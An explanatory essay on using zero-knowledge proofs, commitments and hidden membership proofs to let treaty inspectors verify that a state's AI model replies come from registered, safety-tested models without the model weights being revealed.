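# Zero-knowledge proofs that a running AI model belongs to a declared set

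## What an inspector would check, and the cryptography it needs

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the operator of an AI model show which model produced an output without disclosing the model. The operator first publishes a short value that fixes the model's contents, and can then attach to each output a proof that the model with those contents produces it from a given input. The AI company Anthropic released a prototype in November 2026, and its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as one possible use. A government could declare its models to foreign inspectors and then prove, output by output, that its data centres are running them.

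Suppose a treaty lets a state deploy a powerful model widely only after the model has passed agreed safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) uses this kind of rule as an example. The state has registered forty models with an inspectorate. An inspector has a prompt and the reply that one of the state's data centres served, and she wants to know whether a registered model wrote it. The state will not show her the models' weights, the learned numbers that together with the architecture determine what a model computes. If she had them, she could run the prompt again and compare the replies.

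The state has reason to keep the weights secret because anyone with a copy can run the model. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as the core property of an AI laboratory, with economic value now and perhaps strategic value later. The state may want to hide much more than the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the replies of commercial model services, also protects the number and width of the layers, the number format, the hidden instructions the operator puts before a user's prompt, and any reasoning the user does not see.

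The inspector worries that the operator will secretly replace the declared model with something else. Song lists ways a commercial provider could do this to save money: using a smaller model under heavy load, lowering numerical precision, skipping layers, or reusing a stored answer to a similar request. A state might have other motives, and could run a model that never underwent safety testing, or a registered model after further training has removed its safeguards. The text of a reply does little to rule out either. Test prompts are of limited help, because a dishonest operator who recognises them can route them to an approved model.

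Special hardware offers one way around the deadlock. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, a feature that vendors sell as confidential computing. The research organisation FAR.AI, on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, describes this statement as proof that nobody has tampered with the code on the chips. Song objects that the inspector must then trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break current versions of confidential computing. Such trust is a lot to ask of two rival states, especially if the chip maker is based in one of them. A cryptographic proof rests instead on mathematical assumptions that both sides can study for themselves.

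### What the data centre computes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for such models, uses Qwen2.5-32B as its running example. This open model has about 32 billion weights and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. In a forward pass, the tokens go through a stack of layers, 64 in this model. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by large matrices of weights, and a step called attention mixes in information from earlier positions. The pass ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks the next token from those scores.

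A model serves a reply in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt, and the chips can work on all positions at once because every prompt token is already available. Generation is slower because each new token depends on the one before it and needs its own pass. The prover, the party that runs the model and produces the proofs, avoids most of this slowness because the reply already exists when it starts the proof. It can append the reply to the prompt and process the whole text as it would a prompt. Solberg counts P + G − 1 positions for a prompt of P tokens and a reply of G tokens, since the last token is never fed back into the model. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with a reply of 200 therefore takes a single forward pass over 1,199 positions.

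Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer holds many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a layer has 128 experts and a token uses eight. Llama 4 Maverick, the open model from Meta on which Anthropic tested its prototype, has 400.7 billion weights, but one token uses only 16.15 billion of them, about 4 percent, which are called the active parameters. The distinction affects how much computation is needed, because any method of fixing which model was declared has to cover all 400.7 billion weights, while computing one token uses only the active parameters.

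### Fixing a model without showing it

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same digest, but changing a single bit of the file gives a digest that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest.

From a hash one can build a commitment. When long chess games still broke off for the night, the player to move wrote the next move on a slip of paper, sealed it in an envelope and left it with the arbiter. The player could not change the move overnight, and the opponent could not prepare an answer to it. Cryptographers call these two properties binding and hiding. For a model with weights W, the state draws a random string r and publishes

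c = H(r, W),

where H is the hash function. The value c is a model commitment. It is binding because a second set of weights that matched c would give two inputs with the same digest. It hides W because of r. Without the random string, anyone with a guess about the weights could hash the guess and compare. An inspector could find out in this way whether the state's model is a copy of a published one, or whether two data centres run the same model.

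Solberg uses a commitment with no random string, which works well for open models because anyone can recompute it from the public weights and confirm that it belongs to the stated model. Song designs for closed models and needs a hiding commitment, which outsiders cannot recompute. Our inspector also deals with closed models, so she needs something beyond the forty values on her list to tie each one to a model that passed its tests.

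A single digest over hundreds of billions of numbers is also clumsy, since checking any part of the file means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree solves this. The state cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, and then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until one remains, called the root. Changing any block would change the root. To show that a block belongs under the root, the state supplies the block and the neighbouring digest at each level. The inspector hashes the block, hashes the result with each neighbouring digest in turn, and checks that the final digest matches the root. She needs three neighbouring digests if there are eight blocks, and about thirty if there are a billion. The same construction works for a list of models.

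The chess envelope is a misleading comparison in one respect, because the arbiter opened it the next morning, whereas the state never wants to open its commitment.

### Proving something about a closed envelope

A proof system is a procedure a prover uses to convince a checker that a statement is true. Here the checker is the inspector, whom cryptographers call the verifier. An honest prover must be able to convince her. The harder requirement is soundness, which means that a cheating prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement past the check, whatever it tries.

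Hash-based commitments need a stronger version. A 256-bit digest is far shorter than a model, so an enormous number of different weight files share any given digest, even though nobody can find two of them. Proving only that some weights exist that match c and produce this reply is therefore nearly worthless, since that may well be true of almost any reply. The proof has to establish that the prover has such weights. Cryptographers call this knowledge soundness and define it through an extractor, an efficient procedure that could recover the weights from any prover able to pass the check. Knowledge soundness and binding together are enough for the inspector, because the only weights the state can have for c are the ones it committed to. Song requires knowledge soundness for a similar reason, because the claim there is that the provider holds a record of the whole computation.

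Zero knowledge protects the inspected state by ensuring that a proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. The formal test again uses an imaginary program, a simulator, which is given only the public statement and must produce something that the inspector could not tell apart from a real proof. If such a program exists, she cannot learn anything from the proof that she could not have computed without it. The definition does not protect information in the statement itself. In Song's design, the simulator is given upper limits on the model's size, so those limits are public, and a state that wanted to hide them would have to negotiate a different statement.

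*Sable*'s proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge, and the state in our case needs zero knowledge above all. Each proof reveals the symbols at 153 random places in an encoded copy of every column of weights. The encoding doubles a column's length, and any half of the encoded symbols determines the whole. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would give a recipient enough to recover every weight by linear algebra, and says that the system as built is for models whose weights are already public. An inspectorate that checked 300 replies a day would collect that many proofs in a little over two months.

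Most work on closed models aims at a zkSNARK, which *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) expands as "Zero-Knowledge Succinct Non-Interactive Argument of Knowledge". "Argument" means soundness holds against provers with limited computing power. "Succinct" means the proof is short and quick to check compared with the computation behind it, so the inspector doesn't need her own data centre. "Non-interactive" means the prover sends one file and needs no reply, so the inspector can store the file, check it a year later or pass it to another party to the treaty. As Song points out, zero knowledge must then hold against anyone who might receive the file.

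In an interactive proof, the checker sends random challenges after the prover has fixed its claims, and a cheating prover fails because it cannot predict them. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by having the prover hash everything it has sent so far and use the digest as the next challenge. But a cheating prover can then keep changing some detail and hashing again until it gets a favourable challenge, so the chance of success on a single try has to be tiny. Solberg gives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive proof and multiplies it by the number of hashes the cheating prover can compute. With 2⁶⁴ hashes, the number Song assumes, the result is 2⁻³⁹, or about one chance in 550 billion. An inspector can treat that chance as negligible, provided that the underlying assumptions about hash functions hold.

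### Three questions about one reply

With these tools the inspector can put her problem more exactly. She has three things to find out:

- Did the reply come from the weights behind a particular model commitment?
- Is that commitment on the declared set, the list that the state registered?
- Was this all the computing that took place?

An inference proof shows that a reply came from the committed model. In Solberg's version, the statement being proved contains the model commitment, the prompt, the reply, the sampling rule and a random number chosen by the person asking. The random number prevents the server from choosing among possible samples. The sampling rule specifies when a reply must end, because otherwise the server could cut a valid reply short and still pass the check.

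The prompt is also a problem, because operators usually put their own instructions in front of what the user typed, so the inspector may hold only part of the input. Solberg has the client reject a proof unless she receives the full sequence. Song keeps the extra instructions secret but makes the provider commit to them in advance, which seems closer to what a state would accept. A proof also needs an exact relation, but models normally run in floating point, where rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds its numbers. *Sable* and Anthropic's prototype both apply the proof to a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic, which leaves open how closely that version matches the one that serves users.

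If the state is willing to say which of the forty models wrote the reply, the inspector can check membership in the declared set by looking for c on her list. The state may not want to say, since its answers would show over time which model does which work. It then needs a membership proof, which establishes that c is on the list without revealing which entry it is. The membership proof and the proof that the reply came from the model must also concern the same c. Otherwise, the state could run an undeclared model, prove that the reply came from it, and attach a valid membership proof for a declared model.

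Even when the proofs are joined correctly, they show only that the running model is one the state registered. Baker and colleagues separate checking that a declaration is accurate from checking that the declared model has the properties the rules demand. Safety tests belong to the second task, and somebody has to run them on the exact weights behind each commitment. Inference proofs can help with this too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that outside evaluators could use them to confirm that the model they are testing is the one users get.

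Proofs about individual replies cannot establish what all of a data centre's chips are doing. If 1,000 of its 10,000 chips serve registered models and the other 9,000 run something the inspector has never heard of, every proof she asks for will still verify. Song explicitly says that the proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but leaves open which processor did the work. Constantin also mentions that regulators could check that a provider's chips were serving approved models. That is reasonable for the chips behind a given reply, but the proofs cannot show that the remaining chips were idle or doing lawful work.

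Finding that out means counting chips, watching what enters and leaves the buildings, and looking for buildings that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres and undeclared use of known ones as separate problems, each with its own methods, from power meters to whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verifying a property of every run of a model as difficult, and keeping the weights in a small number of monitored places as the most promising approach. The value of the cryptography depends heavily on these checks. A state that wants to cheat will do it wherever detection is least likely, so by Baker and colleagues' reasoning, the chance of catching it is roughly the chance at the weakest point of the whole regime. A smaller soundness error will not help the inspector if she cannot account for the other 9,000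 chips.

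## Theory: proving that a hidden model is on the declared list

The two proofs that the inspector needs fit into one statement. Write D for the declared set and Cᵢ for the model commitment at position i on it. Com(W; r) is the commitment to weights W made with the random string r. F is the whole procedure that turns an input x into a reply y, including the sampling rule and the inspector's random number. The state has to prove that it knows weights W, a string r and a position i such that

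Cᵢ = Com(W; r), Cᵢ is in D, and y = F(W, x).

The inspector sees D, x and y, but never W or r. Whether she sees i depends on the treaty. The same W appears in the first and third conditions, so the two proofs are about the same model.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) complain that people in the cryptocurrency business often call a proof "ZK" just because it is short. A state choosing a proof system should therefore check that it also hides the weights.

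### Letting the inspector see the entry

If the state reveals i, the inspector only has to look up Cᵢ on her list, and the state proves the other two conditions about a commitment both sides can see. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, fits this design. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment for the model and then one proof per request. Forty such commitments come to 260 MB, but the inspectorate could cut its list to 1,280 bytes by keeping only a 32-byte digest of each.

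However, a list entry made with FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for only a limited number of uses, at most 688,127 batches according to Solberg, or roughly 16 million requests according to Pogorelec. Sixteen million requests would last 146 years at 300 audited replies a day. A service that proved 16 million replies a day would need a new commitment every day, and the inspector would want evidence that each new one contained the old weights. *Sable*'s commitment can be used for any number of proofs, but it is not designed to hide the weights.

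A state could also register each model repeatedly to make it harder to tell which replies come from the same model. Suppose it registers each of its forty models 25 times, with a different random string each time, and switches among the 1,000 entries as it likes. The inspector can still look up every entry, but she cannot tell which 25 belong to the same model. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model of 400 billion weights, so 1,000 such commitments would occupy one machine for 27 days. The inspector can still see that all replies under one entry come from the same model. Somebody also has to confirm that every copy contains weights that passed the tests.

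### Hiding the entry

To hide i altogether, the state has to prove that some entry on the list meets the other conditions. A Merkle tree over a list of 1,024 declared models has ten levels, and its public root fixes all the entries. If the state gave the inspector Cᵢ and its ten neighbouring digests, she would learn i, because whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right when she hashes it gives one binary digit of i. Instead, the state uses the entry, the neighbours and the ten left-or-right choices as secret inputs to the proof, and proves that ten hashes lead from the entry to the public root.

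How much computation the proof takes depends on the hash function. Many proof systems break a computation into constraints, each roughly one multiplication of secret numbers, and ordinary hash functions need many constraints because they shuffle individual bits. In the slides for their *Curve Trees* talk, Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp (2023) give about 800,000 constraints for a Merkle path with SHA-256 and about 45,000 with a hash built from elliptic curves. One SHA-256 step usually takes about 25,000 constraints, so the larger figure suggests a path of about 32 levels. Ten levels would then need about 250,000 constraints with SHA-256 and about 14,000 with the elliptic-curve hash.

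The paper's own construction, the Curve Tree, needs 4,668. Each node is a commitment to its children rather than a hash of them, and a node can have many children, which keeps the path from root to leaf short. Showing this path unchanged would reveal the leaf, so the prover disguises every commitment on the path with fresh randomness and proves at each step that the next commitment is a disguised child of the current one.

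*One-Out-of-Many Proofs* (Groth and Kohlweiss, 2015) uses commitments that can be multiplied together, such as the Pedersen commitment c = gᵐhʳ, instead of a tree. Here m is the committed value, which for a model could be a digest of its weights, and r is random. The public numbers g and h belong to a group in which nobody can feasibly work out which power of g equals h. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, and dividing them gives a commitment to the difference.

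Suppose the state makes a fresh commitment C′ to the value inside Cᵢ and divides it by each of the 1,024 entries. Dividing by Cᵢ gives a commitment to zero, while dividing by a different model's entry gives a commitment to some other value. So the state only has to prove that it can open one of the 1,024 quotients to zero, without revealing which one.

The proof stays short because it works on the ten binary digits of i:

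1. The state commits to each digit and proves that it is 0 or 1. It also commits to some correction values, which it needs at the end.
2. The inspector sends a random number t.
3. For each digit iₖ the state returns fₖ = iₖt + aₖ, where aₖ is a random mask that hides the digit.
4. For every position j on the list, the inspector multiplies ten factors. She takes fₖ where the k-th digit of j is 1, and t − fₖ where it is 0.
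5. She raises each quotient to the product for its position, multiplies the results together, and checks that the total, after the corrections, opens to zero.

At the true position, all ten factors contain t, so the product contains t¹⁰. At any other position, at least one digit differs and t cancels out of that factor, so the product contains at most t⁹. The corrections remove the lower powers and leave only the true quotient. A cheating state would have had to choose its corrections before it knew t.

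Groth and Kohlweiss give a proof size of 32(7 log₂ N + 1) bytes for a list of N entries, which is 2,272 bytes for the list of 1,024. The prover computes roughly N log₂ N exponentiations and the inspector roughly N. Older proofs that one of several statements is true grow in direct proportion to the length of the list. A prover that can open every commitment on the list does much less work, about 30,000 multiplications and forty new commitments in this case. A government that held all the random strings could take this shortcut, but a company that could open only its own entries could not.

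| Declared models | Hashes in a Merkle path | One-out-of-many proof | Prover's exponentiations | Inspector's exponentiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, padded to 64 | 6 | 1,376 bytes | 384 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2,272 bytes | 10,240 | 1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 4,512 bytes | 21 million | 1 million |

An accumulator avoids this growth by compressing the whole set into one number. *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2002) represents each member by a prime number and computes with remainders modulo n, the product of two large secret primes. To illustrate with tiny primes, if three models are 3, 5 and 7, the accumulator is v = u¹⁰⁵, where u is a public starting value and 105 = 3 · 5 · 7. The witness for model 5 is w = u²¹, because w⁵ = v. The state can prove in zero knowledge that a committed number has such a witness,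 and the work this takes does not depend on how many models are on the list. Adding a model 11 means raising v and every existing witness to the 11th power.

Removing a model means taking a root of v, which is easy only for someone who knows the two factors of n. Anyone who knows the factors could also produce a witness for an undeclared model, so the state must not know them. The inspectorate could generate n, but a third country relying on the proofs would then have to trust the inspectorate. Decentralized Thoughts (2020), a blog on cryptography, names trusted setup and heavier computation as the main drawbacks of accumulators compared with Merkle trees.

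A constant proof size does not help much on a short list either. Groth and Kohlweiss put the proofs of an anonymous payment scheme built on such an accumulator at about 50,000 bytes. By their formula, a one-out-of-many proof would reach that size only on a list of about 2²²³ entries. That payment scheme used a wasteful technique which Camenisch and Lysyanskaya avoid, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of one-out-of-many proofs. For a few thousand models, all three methods are practical, and the choice depends mostly on which one fits the inference proof.

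### Tying the list to the reply

The state cannot put Cᵢ itself in the inference proof, since the inspector would recognise it. With Pedersen commitments it can re-randomise instead. It draws a fresh random number s and computes

C′ = Cᵢ · hˢ = gᵐhʳ⁺ˢ,

which contains the same value as Cᵢ under a new random part. The membership proof shows that C′ is a disguised copy of some entry on the list. The inference proof shows that the reply came from the weights inside C′. Because the commitment is binding, both proofs must be about the same model, and because s is new for every reply, two replies from one model carry commitments that look unrelated. Campanelli and colleagues call the membership half "select and rerandomize" and have published code for it.

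But a model has billions of weights, and the inference proof has to use them. One option is to commit to the weights with a homomorphic scheme, in which commitments can be added together, as in Pedersen's. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a language model was trained, commits to each row of a weight matrix separately, with its own random blinder. When the auditor takes a random combination of the rows, the blinders combine in the same way, and the result is still a hiding commitment. Each blinder serves the same purpose for its row as the random string r. This matters because a row of low-precision weights takes relatively few values in practice and is easier to guess than a whole model.

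Hash-based commitments lack this algebraic structure, so a new random string gives an unrelated digest. Song proves that a hash-based scheme which keeps showing pieces of the same encoded weights must eventually reveal them. A commitment used for an unlimited number of proofs must therefore either be re-randomisable or never show those pieces. Song takes the second approach. For each proof, the design draws 123 random columns of the encoded weight table and checks their contents and Merkle paths inside the proof.

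Hidden membership therefore seems close to achievable. Song's proof already recomputes the model commitment from its secret parts and compares the result with a public value. If the declared set were a Merkle tree with these model commitments as leaves, the state could keep the commitment secret too and hash ten more times to reach the root. A single proof would then cover everything, with no need to pass a re-randomised commitment between two proofs. If separate proofs were more convenient, the state could commit to Cᵢ again, as C′ = H(s, Cᵢ), and open C′ inside both, which would add one hash to each proof.

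Linking the list to the inference proof takes a lot of computation if the two use unrelated commitments to the weights. The state then has to prove that both commit to the same W, and the direct way is to hash the whole model again inside a proof. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes per step, so hashing one model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights at one byte each, takes about 6.3 billion steps, compared with ten for the membership path in a list of 1,024 such models.

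Song reports that a one-time proof that the commitment to Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) is well formed took 3,624 seconds on a consumer graphics card. This proof checks rather different things from a plain hash, but it also has to cover every weight, so its running time is a rough guide. Scaled in proportion to 400.7 billion weights, it would take four weeks on the same card. A state could accept that delay once per model, at registration, but hardly for every reply. It therefore makes sense to register the commitment that the inference proof will later use.

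When the two proofs are linked this way, most of the work goes into proving inference. The earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply has 1,199 positions, each using 16.15 billion active parameters, for a total of about 19 trillion multiplications. The membership path needs about 250,000 constraints, even with SHA-256. Inference proofs use a technique called sumcheck to avoid proving every multiplication separately, which narrows the gap, but inference still takes far more work. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is also about 8,000 times as large in bytes as a one-out-of-many proof over 1,024 models.

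Hiding the commitment may take more computation than proving that it is on the list. FlashProve's checker works directly with the public 6.5 MB commitment, so hiding it would require either redesigning the commitment or proving, inside a second proof, that the check succeeded. That second proof would have to cover the whole check, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Nobody seems to have measured this for a large model.

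### When the shape gives the model away

The benefit of hiding i depends on how many entries the inspector cannot rule out. The function F depends on the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers, their width, and the number of experts in each. If the proof uses a public F, the inspector can rule out every entry with a different architecture. If 1,024 models were split evenly among 32 architectures, she would be left with 32 candidates, but the split is unlikely to be that even. A state's newest and largest model may well be the only one with its architecture, and it is probably the model whose use the state most wants to conceal.

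Other traces can also give away the hidden model. A bigger model tends to need a bigger proof, which takes longer to produce. Song therefore requires that a proof's size, its arrival time, its place in the queue and any failure to produce it must not depend on secrets. Opening the weights at a public position that belongs to one matrix also reveals which matrix it was. Some clues lie outside the proof. Commercial services usually report how many tokens a reply contained, and two models with different vocabularies will often split the same text into different numbers of tokens. An inspector who has used the models as a customer might also recognise their style.

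One remedy is a disjunctive proof, which shows that the reply came from F₁ or F₂ or F₃, and so on through every architecture on the list. The prover runs only one of them but must produce a convincing branch of the proof for each. In the basic version the proof contains every branch, so with 32 architectures that each need as large a proof as FlashProve's test model, it would grow from 18.78 MB to about 600 MB. The one-out-of-many shortcut does not apply directly, because it requires every branch to be the same simple statement about a different commitment.

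The alternative is to pad every model to a common shape. Narrow matrices get extra zeros, and a shallow model gets extra layers that pass their input through unchanged. Each model then takes as much computation to prove as the largest. If the largest uses 16 billion active parameters, a model with 1 billion would take sixteen times as much computation as it would without padding. A treaty could reduce this overhead by sorting models into a few size classes and padding only within each class, and the state would then reveal only a model's class.

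Song partly does this. It stores the description of the layers as secret data next to the weights, and the proof reads it from there. For a model of the Qwen3-0.6B class, this adds 300,000 to 400,000 cells (entries in the table of numbers that the proof covers). A proof for Qwen3-0.6B has a total of 1.47 billion cells. The profiles for dense models (those without experts) still fix the models' rough dimensions, and Song leaves hiding across different architectures for later work.

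No published system appears to combine a hidden membership proof with an inference proof for a large language model. *Sable* uses a public Merkle root, FlashProve uses a downloaded commitment, and Song's design uses a model commitment that is part of the public statement. Hidden membership proofs are more mature than inference proofs. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can conceal payments, already uses them, and Campanelli and colleagues name whitelists as another application. In *Curve Forests*, Campanelli, Hall-Andersen and Kamp extend the method to several hidden members at once. That would suit a reply that passed through more than one model, such as when a second model summarises the first one's reasoning.

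Arms-control researchers have at least stated this goal. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists "deployment of only whitelisted models" among the things the system should be able to check. The preferred approach is to evaluate the evidence in an isolated facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative alternative if they mature.

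### What gets onto the list, and when it comes off

The relation would still hold if the state had retrained a model after its safety tests and registered the new version, so each entry needs its own evidence. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* describes one form of evidence, an attestation that combines proofs of a model's outputs over a whole test set. The attestation helps the inspector if it refers to the same commitment that is on the list. Otherwise, somebody has to prove that the two commitments contain the same weights, which may involve a lot of hashing. Even if auditors have examined the weights, showing that they match a commitment does not show how much computation they need.

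The relation also treats D as fixed, but a real list changes. If auditors find a dangerous flaw and the inspectorate withdraws a model, the model's old Merkle path still leads to the old root, so a proof against that root still verifies. Each proof must therefore name the version of the list it uses, and the inspector must know which version was in force when the data centre served the reply. She must also be sure that every party to the treaty holds the same list, because a state could otherwise show different versions to different inspectors.

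Large registries use complex methods for this. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's scheme, each member updates its own witness from a public archive of additions and deletions. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and Papadopoulos describe an append-only dictionary for public logs. In older designs, one kind of proof grew in proportion to the entire log. A list of 1,024 models is small enough to need neither method. At 32 bytes per entry, it takes up 32 kilobytes, so every party can keep a full copy of every version and rebuild the tree with 1,023 hashes whenever a model joins or leaves.

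## Theory: proving that an output follows from committed weights

The state must still prove the third condition, y = F(W, x), without showing the inspector the weights or the model's intermediate values. The fastest systems all use roughly the same method. The prover writes the forward pass as equations between large tables of numbers, reduces the equations to claims about single values at random points, and proves the last of these claims using the model commitment.

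### From a forward pass to equations

The equations hold in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Each sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 is 19, and −1 is the same number as 100. *Sable* uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 2,130,706,433 because any number in this field fits in one 32-bit machine word.

A field has no fractions in the everyday sense, so the prover works with an integer model. In *Sable* the weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, and the numbers that pass from layer to layer have 24 bits. (Song keeps the floating-point model and proves that sampled pieces of its computation stay within rounding error.)

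Matrix products consist of additions and multiplications, so they are already field equations. Three other kinds of step are not: rounding, the activation function (a fixed curve that each layer applies to single numbers), and softmax, which turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to one. For these, the prover adds extra numbers to its tables, such as the remainders from rounding, and shows that they obey simple rules. Solberg counts about 600 billion numbers that the prover must commit to for a text of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B.

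### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Suppose the prover claims that a matrix C is the product of the weights W and the inputs X. Checking a few entries of C would rarely find a single wrong entry among millions. The protocol therefore turns each matrix into a polynomial, so that one wrong entry changes the polynomial's value at almost every point.

For a 2 by 2 matrix M with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the polynomial is

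M(r, s) = (1 − r)(1 − s)·M₀₀ + (1 − r)s·M₀₁ + r(1 − s)·M₁₀ + rs·M₁₁.

When r and s are 0 or 1, three of the terms vanish and the formula returns one entry. Other values of r and s give a mixture of all four. Cryptographers call this polynomial the multilinear extension of the table, since it is the only one that matches every entry and contains no variable to a power above one. A table with 2ⁿ entries gets n variables, one for each binary digit of an entry's position. For the product of two matrices,

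C(r, s) = Σₖ W(r, k) · X(k, s),

where k runs over the ordinary positions, here 0 and 1. Neither side contains r or s to a power above one, and the two sides agree whenever r and s are 0 or 1, so they agree everywhere.

Take p = 101. Let W have rows (2, 3) and (5, 7), and let X have rows (1, 4) and (6, 2). Then C has rows (20, 14) and (47, 34), and the check goes like this:

1. The inspector picks r = 3 and s = 5 at random. From the claimed C she gets C(3, 5) = 8·20 − 10·14 − 12·47 + 15·34 = −34, which is 67 modulo 101.
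2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = W(3, k)·X(k, 5), which works out to 75 + 37k + 82k².
3. She checks that g(0) + g(1) = 75 + 93 = 168, which is 67.
4. She picks k = 7 at random and computes g(7) = 9.
5. The prover states that W(3, 7) = 39 and X(7, 5) = 8. She checks that 39·8 = 312, which is 9.

She began with a claim about a whole matrix and now has only two values left to verify.

If the prover had changed the last entry of C from 34 to 35, C(3, 5) would go up by 15, to 82, and the honest g would fail step 3 because it adds up to 67. The prover could instead send 75 + 52k + 82k², which adds up to 82. At k = 7 this gives 13, but the true product is 9, so the prover must lie about W(3, 7) or X(7, 5), and the verifier still has to check both.

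A false claim could pass the check by chance in two ways. If r or s is 0, the wrong entry drops out of C(r, s), which happens for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs. The false polynomial might also agree with the true one at the chosen k, since two different polynomials of degree two can agree at up to 2 of the 101 points. Together, these give the false claim at most a 4 percent chance of passing. *Sable* draws these random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, built on top of the 31-bit field, which makes this chance negligible.

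Steps 2 to 4 are one round of the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. A longer sum takes one round for each binary digit of k, and each round halves the remaining table. A false claim passes all n rounds with probability at most nd/|F|, where d is the degree of the polynomials and |F| is the size of the field.

This also saves the prover most of its work. Multiplying a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix by the inputs at 1,199 positions takes about 31 billion multiplications. The prover does them once, in the ordinary way, to run the model. The proof then adds work proportional to the size of the tables, which hold 26 million weights and 6 million inputs.

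The claim X(7, 5) = 8 is about the output of an earlier step, so the prover proves that step next, and so on backwards. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, reduces a claim about each layer of a computation to a claim about the layer before it, until only things the inspector knows or can check are left. In a language model, the chain ends at the prompt. The inspector knows the prompt's tokens, and one more sumcheck ties them to the committed table that assigns each token its starting numbers. *Sable* therefore goes through the model twice, forwards to compute and commit, then backwards to prove.

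### Rounding, softmax and other lookups

After a matrix product, the integer model has to shrink large sums back to a few bits. Suppose it divides 1,003 by 16 and rounds to 63. The prover supplies the 63, and the remainder 1,003 + 8 − 16·63 = 3 must lie between 0 and 15 (adding 8 makes the division round to the nearest integer). The wrong answers 62 and 64 would give 19 and −13, both outside that range. But a field has no order, and −13 is the same element as p − 13, so the proof can't check the range by comparing numbers directly. The prover instead shows that the remainder appears in a public table of the numbers 0 to 15.

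A table can also represent a function, with an input and its rounded output in each row. *Sable* looks up the exponentials in softmax in a table of 2²³ rows. The model first subtracts each attention score from the largest in its row of scores. The table has no negative inputs, so a prover that claimed too small a maximum would have no table entry for the score above it. The 2024 system zkLLM needs only small tables because it splits the input into digits and multiplies the exponentials of the parts. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables of 65,536 rows over a limited range, such as −8 to 8 for the exponential.

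To prove billions of lookups at once, most recent systems use LogUp, an argument that compares two sums of fractions:

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v).

The left side sums over the values aᵢ that the prover looked up. The right side sums over the table, and m(v) counts how often v was looked up. For the values 2, 3 and 3, both sides are 1/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3). If the table stops at 3, a value of 5 would add 1/(Z − 5) to the left side, and no choice of counts could match it.

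The inspector tests the equation at a random Z, which she picks only after the prover has committed to the values and counts. If a row holds an input and an output, a second random number β merges them into one value, input + β·output. The prover then adds the fractions two at a time in a tree and uses GKR to prove that the tree was computed correctly. zkLLM's lookup argument, tlookup, uses a similar identity, but the GKR version doesn't require the prover to commit to further tables that depend on Z.

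Mixture-of-experts models also need a proof that each token went to the experts the router selected, because an operator could otherwise prove every expert's arithmetic while sending tokens to the wrong experts. In *Sable*'s version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the prover names the eighth-highest router score as a threshold and marks eight of the 128 experts. Lookups then show that every marked expert reaches the threshold and that no unmarked expert exceeds it, with a fixed rule for ties.

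### Why nothing may wrap around

A field equation shows only that two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a value can exceed p, a prover may be able to satisfy the equation with the wrong number.

Solberg gives an example from the step that normalises each row of numbers. The model multiplies or divides the row's sum of squares by a power of two to bring it between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶. An honest prover divides 130,050 by 4 and gets about 32,512. A cheating prover could multiply it by 2¹⁴ instead, which gives 2,130,739,200, or p + 32,767. Because field arithmetic is modulo p, this becomes 32,767, which lies in the permitted range. The row's scale would then be wrong by a factor of 256 in the rest of the model. *Sable* prevents this with an extra lookup that limits how large a number the prover may scale up. Another rounding step initially lacked a limit it needed, and a randomised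 search found incorrect values that would have passed. Solberg has since added the limit.

A 31-bit prime leaves little room for the values a model computes, since a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹ and the total in a softmax over a million positions can reach 2³⁰. zkLLM uses a prime of about 255 bits, which holds any value a model produces but needs several machine words to store each number. FlashProve uses a prime of intermediate size, 64 bits.

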